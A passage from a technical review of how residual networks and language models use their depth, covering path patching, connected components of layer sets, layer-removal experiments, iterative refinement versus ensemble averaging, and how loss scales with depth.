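A small horizon forces information through many updates. In a stack of 48 blocks, information from the embedding has to go through at least four other blocks before it reaches the last one if k = 10, and through every other block if k = 1. If a model still worked with a very small horizon, its predictions would have to come from long chains, contrary to the short-path view.

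GPT-2 XL did not work with a small horizon. Its loss was nearly 9 at the smallest values of k, compared with 3.14 for the unaltered model. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. As k increased, the loss fell smoothly towards its normal value, most steeply between k values of about 10 and 25. Miller found no clear horizon in the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

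GPT-2 XL therefore needs connections that skip many updates, but this doesn't mean that paths with few updates are enough. A path can skip 25 blocks in a row and still go through 20 others. The experiment also didn't measure how much of the prediction comes from the direct path, short paths or long paths.

The large losses may be partly due to the unusual inputs the test creates. When k is small, later sublayers can't read the embedding or the first layer's output, and the deletion experiments showed that removing the first layer alone can make a language model almost useless. Large values of k have a different problem, because the limit doesn't affect sublayers close enough to the input to read everything before them. As k rises, more of the network runs normally, which lowers the loss regardless of how later layers use older information.

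Older outputs also become weaker relative to the rest of the stream. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports that the stream's norm in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer. Because each sublayer normalises its input, an update at that growth rate has about 27% of its original relative strength 30 layers later. Recent outputs may therefore matter more because they are larger, even if layers don't specifically build on their immediate predecessors.

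### Replacing the input to chosen paths

Path patching avoids some of the problems with frozen attention patterns. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) starts from the unraveled form of a network, in which the input appears once for each path. To test whether a path matters for a behaviour, the method replaces the input at the start of that path with the input from another text and leaves the other copies unchanged. If the output stays nearly the same, the path was unimportant for that behaviour. The method can test paths through an attention head's query, key and value separately, so it can detect all three kinds of composition.

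They applied it to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including two induction heads. They first tested the minimal explanation, in which the previous-token head supplies the keys, and the queries and values come directly from the embeddings. They then allowed the relevant tokens to reach the induction heads through any first-layer head as well, but excluded tokens further back from the key. The table shows how much of the induction heads' effect on the loss each version explained.

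| Input to the induction heads | Minimal explanation | Refined explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Value (what they copy) | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query (what they search for) | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key (what they search through) | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

A score of 100% means the loss on every token matches the original model's. A score of 0% means the explanation is no better than feeding unrelated text to every path through the induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. The refined version still leaves about half of the effect unexplained. It improved the explanation of the keys only a little, which suggested to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that tokens further back also help the induction heads find a match.

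The improvement for values is evidence of V-composition, since it comes from adding paths through two heads. But some of those paths do very little computation. When a first-layer head attends to its own position, it only applies a linear transformation to the normalised embedding of the token there. A second-layer head can learn to read this transformed copy along with the original. So path length can overstate the number of useful steps, and induction heads show that it can also understate that number.

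The percentages for the minimal explanations of the value, query and key add up to 166%, so they aren't shares of the output. Each separate test leaves the other two inputs intact. When all three are incomplete, the explanations together account for only 28.2%.

Even exact measurements of single paths may not add up to the paths' combined effect. In the earlier example, an update outputs 0.2 only when two amounts of 0.6 arrive together, so removing either amount reduces the output to zero. Each path therefore has an effect of 0.2, and adding the two gives 0.4, which counts their joint effect twice. Measures of connected components avoid this double counting by separating joint effects from individual ones.

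### Removing one complete path

Removing a single connection affects every path that uses it. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) instead isolate one complete path from the embedding to the logits. To remove the path through components a, b and c, they first subtract a's output from b's input and calculate how much b's output changes. They add only this change to c's input, calculate how c's output changes, and apply that change to the residual stream just before the logits. All other components keep their original outputs.

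A language model has too many paths to test each one, so the search starts at the logits and works backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, it recovered 97.5% of the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand and 47.6% of the connections between them.

Brunello and colleagues stop extending a path when the partial path has little effect, on the assumption that longer paths usually contribute less, so their search can't show that long paths are weak. A partial path combines everything that reaches its first component. If two longer paths through that component change a logit by +5 and −5, their combined effect is zero, and the search may discard both. It can also miss large groups of paths that matter together but are individually too weak to pass the threshold, like the paths of length 11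 in the scalar model.

Lowering the threshold exponentially increases the number of paths and the computation needed to find them. The method scored near the top of a benchmark for GPT-2 Small when it replaced each path's input with one from a contrasting prompt, but on a Qwen2.5 model it did little better than choosing connections at random (0.35 versus 0.28 on one measure). Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few connections in the deeper model. They don't report how much of the output comes from paths of each length.

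### Splitting a model into virtual weights

Methods based on fixed attention patterns are harder to apply when a model has MLPs, because the output is no longer linear in the embeddings. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study a one-layer transformer with attention and an MLP. They replace the MLP with 4,096 units called features, which are easier to interpret than the MLP's neurons, and track the small error this introduces. They then multiply out the matrices between tokens, features and logits. Each entry in the result is a virtual weight, which describes the direct effect of one unit on another.

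These weights fall into six families. Counting attention and the MLP as separate blocks, they form paths of up to length two:

| Path | Virtual weights it uses | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Token to logit | 0 |
| Attention only | Token to logit through a head | 1 |
| MLP only | Token to feature, then feature to logit | 1 |
| Attention and MLP | Token to feature through a head, then feature to logit | 2 |

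The sixth family determines the attention patterns, so it affects every path through a head. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expansion has about 331 million virtual weights.

Testing paths separately can be misleading. For example, given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts a final "E", but the direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and everything that comes through the MLP to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score, while their scores for other tokens conflict. Each of these groups of paths would have failed in a test like the one by Dong and colleagues.

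Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight affects the model's predictions and removed the weights with the least effect. The loss was initially 3.38. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised it by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Most virtual weights are therefore unnecessary for typical predictions. Weights that lead directly to the logits generally had larger effects than those that lead to features or determine attention.

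This still doesn't give a share for each path length. The weights from features to logits belong both to paths through the MLP alone and to paths through attention and the MLP, so removing a weight affects both lengths. The two routes into the MLP also interact. For example, one feature responds mainly to line breaks in computer code. Attention supplies evidence that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other whitespace. The direct connection from the current token suppresses the feature at other whitespace, so it responds strongly only at line breaks. Because this response depends on both routes, the feature's contribution to the logits can't be divided between path lengths one and two without an arbitrary choice.

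## Measuring what layers compute only together

When an update depends on two earlier contributions at once, methods that follow single paths have to count the joint effect twice or leave it out. Kim and Lim measure the joint effect directly by calculating the part of the output that appears only when all the layers in a chosen set run. They call this the set's connected component, and they tracked it through the training of seven language models.

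### From two layers to many

Let h be the residual stream as it enters layer i, and let layer j come next. Their updates are gᵢ and gⱼ, so after both layers the stream is

h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h))

If the model skipped layer i, layer j would write gⱼ(h) instead. The connected component of the pair is the difference that layer i makes to layer j's update:

gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

It is zero if layer j writes the same thing either way. In the earlier example, where an update outputs 0.2 only when two amounts of 0.6 arrive together, it is 0.2.

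The same quantity can be calculated from four runs. Let F(S) be the stream after running only the layers in the set S, in their usual order, and F(∅) the untouched input h. Then

U(i,j) = F(i,j) − F(i) − F(j) + F(∅)

For three layers, the formula becomes

U(1,2,3) = F(1,2,3) − F(1,2) − F(1,3) − F(2,3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(∅)

Each layer's own effect occurs in two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes it once too often, and the formula adds it back. For a set T of k layers, the general rule is

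U(T) = Σ (−1)^(k − |S|) F(S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T, and |S| is the number of layers in S. This is the inclusion-exclusion principle, and it requires 2ᵏ runs, or 64 for six layers.

Half of these runs include the last layer, and each has a partner that differs only in leaving it out. The difference between the partners is the last layer's update, so for three layers

U(1,2,3) = g₃(F(1,2)) − g₃(F(1)) − g₃(F(2)) + g₃(h)

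The connected component therefore consists entirely of the last layer's updates for different inputs. Kim and Lim divide its length by the length of the last layer's update when all the earlier layers in the set have run. A normalised value of 1 means that the component is as long as that update. A value of 0 means either that the last layer's update does not depend on the earlier layers or that its response is a sum of responses to smaller groups of them.

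### Subsets and paths

The unraveled view of Veit and colleagues lists every path, whereas inclusion-exclusion isolates U(T), what a set of layers T adds beyond all its subsets. The two agree in a linear network, where U(T) is the contribution of the path that goes through every layer in T and no others. For two linear layers, this contribution is J₂J₁h.

When updates are nonlinear, the output is no longer a sum over separate paths, but it is still a sum of connected components. F(T) is exactly the sum of U(S) over all subsets S of T, and this doesn't require choosing a centre.

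The second-order term in Dherin and Munn's expansion is a linear approximation to the connected component of a pair of layers. In the example with updates z and z² and a multiplier of 0.1, the second-order term was 0.02 and the third-order term was 0.001. The connected component is their sum, 0.1 × (1.21 − 1) = 0.021. The order of a connected component is the number of layers involved, while the order of a term in the expansion is its power of the multiplier.

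However, a connected component of order six doesn't require a path of length six. Five layers could each read only the original embedding, and a sixth could combine their results. If the sixth layer's response depended on all five together, the component could be large even though no information passed through more than two layers in a row.

### Growth during training

Kim and Lim used published checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. The models have 16 to 32 layers. The baseline was the untrained model for Pythia and the earliest available checkpoint for the others. They measured every window of two to six adjacent layers on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and averaged the results. The table shows the normalised values at the baseline and the last checkpoint.

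| Layers in the window | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-1B | Amber-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.04 → 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The value rose in all 35 combinations of model and window size. At the baseline, the value was much smaller for larger windows, and training removed most or all of this decline. By comparison, the scalar model with a = 0.26, which reproduces the 5-to-17 range of Veit and colleagues, would give 0.21 for two layers and 0.0004 for six.

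In Pythia-1.4B, the values stayed near their starting level until the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. In Pythia-410M, the strongest components formed in a band of fairly early layers, though not the very first ones.

Part of the growth in larger windows may come from larger updates by earlier layers, because the normalisation corrects only for the size of the last layer's update. If every earlier layer's update were s times as large, the leading part of a six-layer component would grow by a factor of s⁵, provided the changes were small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that the interaction between two changes is at most the product of their sizes and the maximum curvature of the function that receives them.

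In Amber-7B, the two-layer value grew by a factor of 1.71. Compounded over the five neighbouring pairs in six layers, that gives 1.71⁵, or about 15, which is close to the measured 14-fold growth for six layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the same calculation gives 19, but the measured growth was 64-fold. Stronger influence between neighbouring layers could therefore explain the growth in Amber, but it does not seem to be enough to explain the growth in Pythia.

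A different measure also suggests that training makes parts of a model work together. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output over 100 generated tokens, then estimated synergy, the information that two heads provide only in combination. In Pythia-1B, synergy gradually became concentrated in the middle layers during training. This supports the finding only indirectly, because these statistics don't show that one head uses another's output.

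### Deleting the joint part

To test whether connected components affect predictions, Kim and Lim calculated a window's component, subtracted it from the stream immediately after the window's last layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied perplexity.

| Layers in the window | Pythia-6.9B, component | Pythia-6.9B, random | Amber-7B, component | Amber-7B, random |
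|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 809 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 63 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1,472 | 162 | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 1,253 | 898 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

Deleting the connected component did more harm in all 35 cases. The component is therefore not just an algebraic leftover that later layers ignore.

This control is fairly weak because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions is almost orthogonal to any particular direction that later layers use. Subtracting nearly anything a trained layer writes might therefore do more harm than subtracting a random vector of equal length. A stricter control would subtract another vector that the layer could plausibly write, such as its update for a different token. For six layers in Pythia-6.9B, the component is also longer on average than the last layer's whole update, so even random vectors of that size ruin the model.

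### Similarity and block removal

Pruning methods often look for layers whose representations are similar. Kim and Lim compared the sizes of connected components with scores from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. In all seven models, pairs of layers with higher CKA tended to have smaller connected components, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66.

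They then removed two to four consecutive layers, choosing either the block with the smallest connected component or the block with the highest CKA. In the Pythia models, the two choices led to perplexities within 8% of each other in 10 of 15 comparisons. Removing the block with the highest CKA was less harmful in 12 of the 15, usually by a small margin.

CKA failed to identify which two-layer block could be removed from Amber-7B with the least damage. Removing the block with the highest CKA raised the model's perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the one with the lowest CKA raised it only to 26.9. Removing the block with the smallest connected component raised it to 23.8.

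Layers that hardly affect one another, and so have a small connected component, can still make large individual contributions. In Pythia-1B, the second and third layers had the smallest component of any pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing the pair with the largest component raised it only to 90.6.

### What a large value can mean

The normalised value isn't a share of the output, because the terms in the alternating sum can partly cancel or reinforce one another. A large value can also come from a simple rule, such as when five layers each write a signal and a sixth writes 1 if enough of those signals are present and 0 otherwise.

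| The sixth layer writes 1 if | Normalised value for six layers | Effect of deleting one of the first five layers |
|---|---|---|
| All five signals are present | 1 | The sixth layer writes 0 |
| At least one signal is present | 1 | Its update stays the same |
| At least three signals are present | 6 | Its update stays the same |

In the last row, one selection contains all five earlier layers, five selections contain four, and ten contain three. Their contributions alternate in sign and sum to 1 − 5 + 10 = 6. This is higher than the value in the first row, even though the sixth layer doesn't need all five signals. Subtracting this component from the real output would leave 1 − 6 = −5, a value the layer never writes. Deleting a connected component can therefore do great damage even when the model doesn't need every layer in the set.

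*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same ambiguity for parts of an input. A rule that either of two features can satisfy still produces a joint term in the alternating sum, because "A or B" equals A + B − "A and B".

Updates that oppose the stream have a similar effect. If six layers each subtract 60% of their input, together they just multiply it by 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, yet the normalised six-layer value is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. This may happen in practice, since Fagnou and colleagues suspected that sublayers in a trained transformer cancel part of the stream.

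Alternating sums also magnify errors. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) shows that independent errors in the separate runs add up, so the variance doubles with each additional member of the set. A six-layer component combines 32 versions of the last layer's update. If each version contained an independent disturbance a quarter as long as the actual update, the disturbances alone would produce about 1.4, the same value as in Pythia-6.9B.

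Unfamiliar inputs might explain why deleting the component does so much more harm than deleting a random vector, though purely random disturbances wouldn't. As Kim and Lim acknowledge, skipping layers gives the remaining ones inputs that they never received in training. Those layers' unusual responses would still lie in directions that later layers can read.

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) found that the same layer can make useful corrections to familiar inputs and strongly amplify unfamiliar ones. They trained a 12-layer transformer to infer linear functions from examples. Removing some layers reduced its mean squared error from 0.041 to 0.034 on a wider range of functions, but increased it from 0.000008 to 0.012 on the original range. The inputs were unfamiliar because the data had changed, not because layers were missing, so this is only indirect evidence about connected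 components.

### Joint effects at a distance

Kim and Lim tested only adjacent layers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, applied inclusion-exclusion to the whole depth of four Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They started with the complete model, removed layers in groups of two, and measured the rise in loss. For two groups, the joint term is the rise in loss from removing both minus the sum of the rises from removing each alone. They tested every combination of up to six groups in three of the models, and up to four in Qwen3-14B.

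The sign of the joint term helps distinguish two kinds of dependence. If two layers carry out successive steps of one computation, removing either breaks it, and removing both reduces performance only slightly more than removing one, so the joint term is negative. If either layer can partly replace the other, removing both reduces performance by more than the sum of the two separate reductions, so the term is positive.

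Each model had three to five critical groups, usually near the start. Removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. The joint terms between critical groups were large and negative, which Su and colleagues attribute to the loss levelling off once the model has failed. Among the other groups, the terms were positive for close neighbours and nearly zero for groups more than about ten layers apart.

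Su and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar inputs caused the positive terms. They added each removed layer group's average update to the stream instead of just skipping the layers. The joint term for neighbours rose from 0.38 to 0.55, and they conclude that the term comes from the lost computation. This weakens the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but an average update can't restore what a layer would have added for a particular token.

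*Accordion* (2026) reports the opposite sign in a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Removing three adjacent layers together did only 15–33% of the total damage done by removing each one separately, while removing three widely spaced layers together did 96–103%. The adjacent layers may depend on one another, or removing all three may avoid a mismatch that removing just one creates. The adjacent and spaced groups also contained different layers, so distance may not be the cause.

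Both results suggest that distant layers affect the loss almost independently. If the model relied on a long chain of necessary steps, the joint terms would be negative even between distant layers, because breaking the chain a second time would not raise the loss further. The near-zero terms are evidence against such chains in typical text, unless positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

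A single linear operation can also approximate some of what neighbouring layers compute together. When Su and colleagues replaced each run of removed layers with a linear map fitted to the original model's activations, the average gap between joint and summed damage in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57% to 28% of the joint damage. When they removed 12 of the 32 layers in groups of two, the best choice of groups gave a perplexity of 35.1 with the maps and 84.2 without them, compared with 13.7 for the intact model. So a joint effect across several layers needn't involve several nonlinear steps.

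### Dependent layers in a robust network

A network can have these joint effects and still tolerate the deletion of almost any single layer. Within a window, the effect of deleting one layer is the sum of all the connected components that include it. These components can cancel, as they do when the sixth layer needs only three of five signals.

Backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small, for example, have little effect on indirect object identification when researchers remove them individually, but they take over when the main heads are missing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from a different prompt reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 3.68 logits. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit reduced it even more.

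A layer can also depend substantially on its neighbour and still keep most of its update when that neighbour is deleted. The average two-layer value in the trained Pythia-6.9B is 0.54. If layer j's updates with and without layer i had the same length, this would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.85.

Averages over windows also hide large differences. In Pythia-410M, removing layers 5–8, which have the largest four-layer component, raised perplexity from 34.7 to 15,978. Removing layers 18–21, which have the smallest, raised it to 156. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B work mostly independently but still matter to the prediction, so near-independence may describe late layers better than it describes early ones.

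At least for neighbouring layers, the claim that layers act almost independently therefore describes these models better before training than after it. Kim and Lim leave open whether the dependence between layers lets a model solve harder problems or develops as the model learns to solve them. Their largest window covers less than a fifth of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers, and even a six-layer component may involve only two successive steps. Predictions could therefore still rely mainly on short paths even when neighbouring layers depend strongly on each other.

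## Statistics of layer updates and of loss against depth

Measuring the joint effects of layers takes many runs of a model for each set of layers. Recording every layer's update in a single run, or comparing the losses of models with different depths, takes much less computation. These statistics cover the whole network at once, and they show that most layers of a language model make moderate updates of similar size. Networks that use depth in very different ways could produce this pattern.

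### Three accounts of many small updates

One possibility is composition, in which each layer builds new features from those of earlier layers, such as phrases from words. Another is iterative refinement, in which successive layers correct a single estimate. A third is ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar updates, each approximating the same change, and their errors partly cancel in the sum.

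The claim that layers average like an ensemble is separate from the claim that short paths dominate. Veit and colleagues compared a network's paths to the members of an ensemble, but here the members are layers. Suppose ten layers act directly on the embedding, so no path goes through more than one of them. The network is averaging if each layer supplies a tenth of the same answer plus its own error. If each layer instead supplies a different fact, the paths are just as short, but the network isn't averaging, and deleting a layer loses a fact.

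Averaging can also occur along long paths. For example, thirty layers might form three groups of ten, where all the layers in a group do the same job and each group depends on the results of the one before. Errors would cancel within each group, but a useful path would have to go through at least three updates.

### Iterative refinement in image networks

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed refinement because the ensemble view did not explain why a block still works when its input changes after earlier blocks are deleted or swapped. They proposed that all the blocks in a stage, a run of blocks between two changes in image size, estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the others improve it, so deleting one still leaves the next block with an estimate of the same features, but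 a slightly worse one.

On this view, new levels of features appear only between stages. The 54-block network has three stages of 18 blocks, so it would have about three levels. This would also explain why Veit and colleagues could delete any block except a downsampling block without noticeable harm.

To make the idea testable, let aₖ be the value of a feature after block k, and A the final value it converges to. Greff and colleagues require the error, aₖ − A, to average zero over many images for every block in the stage. Subtracting the conditions for consecutive blocks shows that the average update must also be zero. They checked a 50-layer ImageNet network on 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

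The shrinking spread is weak evidence for refinement. If A is the stage's own last output, the error after a block depends only on the updates still to come, and fewer of these remain after each block. Random updates with an average of zero would pass the same test.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a more specific account of what a refining block does. Let L(h) be the loss if the final classifier read the stream h directly, and let g be the gradient of that loss at h. If a block adds a small update F, then

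L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F·g

The loss falls when F·g is negative, which means that the update points partly against the gradient. For example, if the loss is ½(h − 1)² and h is 0.5, the gradient is −0.5. An update of 0.1 should lower the loss by 0.05, and it actually lowers it by 0.045. Applying the approximation to every block in turn gives

L(final stream) ≈ L(initial stream) + Σ Fⱼ·gⱼ

Training reduces the left side, so it tends to make the terms of the sum negative. Each block then acts like a step of gradient descent on the stream instead of the weights. The approximation leaves out terms that depend on the square of the update, so it is accurate only when updates are small.

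Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between updates and gradients in four image networks with 10 to 54 blocks. The average was negative for every block, and more negative for later ones. In the two networks with no extra convolution layers between stages, the first block's update was up to twice as long as its input, and deleting that block ruined the network's performance. Later blocks made much smaller changes. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks learn new representations and later ones refine them.

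They also looked at borderline images, for which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction. Near the end of the 54-block network, the next block corrected a sizeable share of these. But the refining blocks were not interchangeable. When several blocks shared one set of weights during training, the stream grew uncontrollably and the network overfitted, although existing techniques reduced the problem.

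### Refinement in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the gradient test on Pythia-6.9B with about 16 million tokens. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but chance can't explain them. Virtually all of them fell below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of the cosines between random vectors with the same 8.4 million dimensions.

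With a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest lies in directions that don't change the loss to first order. Negative alignment also doesn't distinguish between the three accounts, because a layer lowers the loss whether it adds an entirely new and useful feature or makes one of many similar attempts.

The tuned lens gives more specific support for refinement. It is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that translates the stream into the form the model's output step uses. The resulting predictions generally improved from layer to layer. A map trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest rise in perplexity, so neighbouring layers must store the developing prediction similarly. They may also compute other things that the lens doesn't detect.

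### Even updates in the middle layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that ensemble averaging best describes most layers of a language model. They ran the 24-layer Pythia-410M on two million tokens of web text and measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. The first and last layers turned the stream by close to 90 degrees. The layers between them turned it much less, all by similar amounts.

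Each token had a sequence of 24 angles, and these sequences formed two clusters. The larger cluster contained 99.6% of the tokens and lay near an idealised pattern in which every middle layer turns the stream by 26 degrees. For the other 0.4%, the stream almost stopped changing partway through the network. The tokens that Liu and colleagues inspected in this smaller cluster were the first tokens of documents. Models from the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families gave broadly similar results.

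Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against composition. They reason that if each layer added a level of abstraction, simple tokens should need fewer layers and stop changing early. But training doesn't reward a model for leaving its later layers idle, and the stream at an easy token may still supply information to later tokens. Twenty-two different steps, each dependent on the last, could also turn the stream by equal angles. And 26 degrees is not a tiny change, since turning the stream that far without changing its length takes an update about 45% as long as the stream.

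Comparing models of different depths gives a better argument. The average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. If layers built up levels of abstraction, a deeper model should instead repeat the early layers of a shallower one and add further levels. The accumulation of updates in the stream can't fully explain the decline. If all updates were orthogonal and equal in length, quadrupling the depth would only halve the average angle, not cut it to about a quarter.

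Liu and colleagues compared the directions of neighbouring updates to distinguish averaging from refinement. They define refinement narrowly, as movement along a smooth path where each step points in nearly the same direction as the next. In the language models, the angles between neighbouring updates were large, so the updates were only weakly correlated. This is evidence against a smooth path, but Greff and colleagues use a looser sense of refinement that doesn't require one, since each update could correct a different error.

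Weakly correlated updates can still produce a good average. Suppose 10% of each update's squared length comes from a part that all layers share and the rest from independent error. Two such updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. In the sum of 24 updates, the shared part makes up 73% of the squared length. But layers that each write a different feature would also have nearly orthogonal updates, so the angles don't show that the layers are averaging.

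### How the loss should fall with depth

Averaging and smooth refinement predict different relations between depth and loss. Suppose ℓ layers each supply 1/ℓ of the required change, with an error of size e/ℓ. If the errors are independent, their sum has a length of about √ℓ × e/ℓ = e/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

In smooth refinement, the layers approximate a curved path by ℓ straight steps, each about 1/ℓ long. The direction of the true path changes during each step by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ, so each step has an error of about 1/ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ/ℓ². Squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³, so doubling the depth cuts the loss to an eighth.

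These exponents depend on how the errors combine and on whether training has finished. An undertrained layer also makes an error in learning its own step, which is proportional to 1/ℓ, as in averaging.

| Use of depth | Error per layer | Loss if errors are independent | Loss if errors align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble averaging | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ | Doesn't fall with depth |
| Smooth refinement, fully trained | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ³ | 1/ℓ² |
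| Smooth refinement, not fully trained | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ | Doesn't fall with depth |

Composition has no single exponent, because the benefit of another level would depend on the structure of the data.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on small residual networks without attention. A teacher network with 128 blocks and fixed random weights converted random inputs into probabilities for 128 possible outputs. Student networks with 6 to 48 blocks learned to reproduce those probabilities. The teacher's stream followed a smooth path when all of its blocks had the same weights, and moved more like a random walk when each block had different weights.

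Students of the random-walk teacher had a depth exponent close to 1 in every setting. Their updates were even across layers, shrank in inverse proportion to depth, and were nearly orthogonal between neighbouring layers, much like those of the language models. Students of the smooth teacher started with an exponent near 1, which approached 3 during training. But when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, training was slow and the exponent was still near 1 when the experiment ended.

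An exponent near 1 can therefore indicate either averaging or smooth refinement with incomplete training. The second explanation is a real possibility for language models, since the next token is often highly predictable. Liu and colleagues set it aside because they want to explain the effect of depth once training has converged. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is a better reason to doubt the second explanation.

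The experiment also doesn't rule out composition in the student. The random-walk teacher is a sequence of 128 different blocks, each acting on the result of the previous ones. Its students can learn to imitate this sequence and still have the update statistics that Liu and colleagues associate with averaging. Those statistics don't show how much one of the student's blocks uses another's output.

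### The fit to real language models

To estimate the exponent for real models, Liu and colleagues assumed that the loss has the form

loss = A/mᵖ + B/ℓ^q + C/Dʳ + L₀

where m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that even a perfect model would have. They fitted the formula to 203 results from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, after excluding the 40 with the highest losses. The depth exponent q was 1.2 ± 0.3, and the width exponent p was 0.98 ± 0.08. When they left the unusual first and last layers out of the layer count, q was 1.1 ± 0.2.

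The formula predicted the losses to within 0.4% on average and was equally accurate on results held out from the fit. An exponent of 3 is six standard errors from 1.2, so if the formula is right, the data clearly conflict with fully trained smooth refinement.

Despite the number of data points, the effect of depth is hard to separate from that of width. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as width to the power 0.67, so a term proportional to 1/ℓ^1.2 behaves much like 1/m^0.8, which is close to the width term, 1/m^0.98. Estimates of the uncertainty also differ. Refitting the formula to 200 random resamples of the data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with the standard error of 0.3. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that Pythia models are also consistent with inverse depth scaling, but calls this evidence "less strongly conclusive"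 because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the formula and did not derive it from first principles. It has separate terms for width and depth, and each additional layer always lowers the predicted loss. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers and found a critical depth beyond which more layers raised the loss, even though the extra layers also added parameters. In their best-known comparison, a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. This is weaker evidence against the formula, because the deeper model was probably about a third narrower, and that alone could have raised its loss.

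The two groups also differ on how to enlarge a model. The exponents of Liu and colleagues imply that the best width and depth grow in proportion. Fahim and Karim find that the best width grows as the computing budget to the power 0.34, and the best depth as the budget to the power of only 0.12. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that ordinary pre-normalised transformers stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512, so inverse depth scaling can describe these models only up to a certain depth.

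### Averaging within groups of layers

Even if averaging explains why extra layers help, the network as a whole may still compose different functions. Liu and colleagues allow for groups of layers that apply different functions in sequence, with averaging inside each group. A deeper model would then have larger groups and more accurate results, but not more steps. In the scalar model, by contrast, the mean path length grows in proportion to depth.

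They illustrated the idea with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model failed, then restored the original stream at one layer and one token position at a time. Restoring it helped in two regions. They interpret the earlier region as layers that combine the words of the name and retrieve related facts, and the later region as layers that use "downtown" to select the city. The benefit fluctuated from layer to layer within each region, which suggests that no single layer holds the answer. This is only one prompt, but it shows how averaging can coexist with a composition of at least two steps.

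Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found similar groups of layers in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. They trained a map like the tuned lens for each layer and compared the directions in which successive maps made their largest corrections. The layers fell into three phases, which covered on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. Early layers establish a set of candidate tokens, middle layers narrow it down, and late layers convert the selected token into the form that the unembedding uses.

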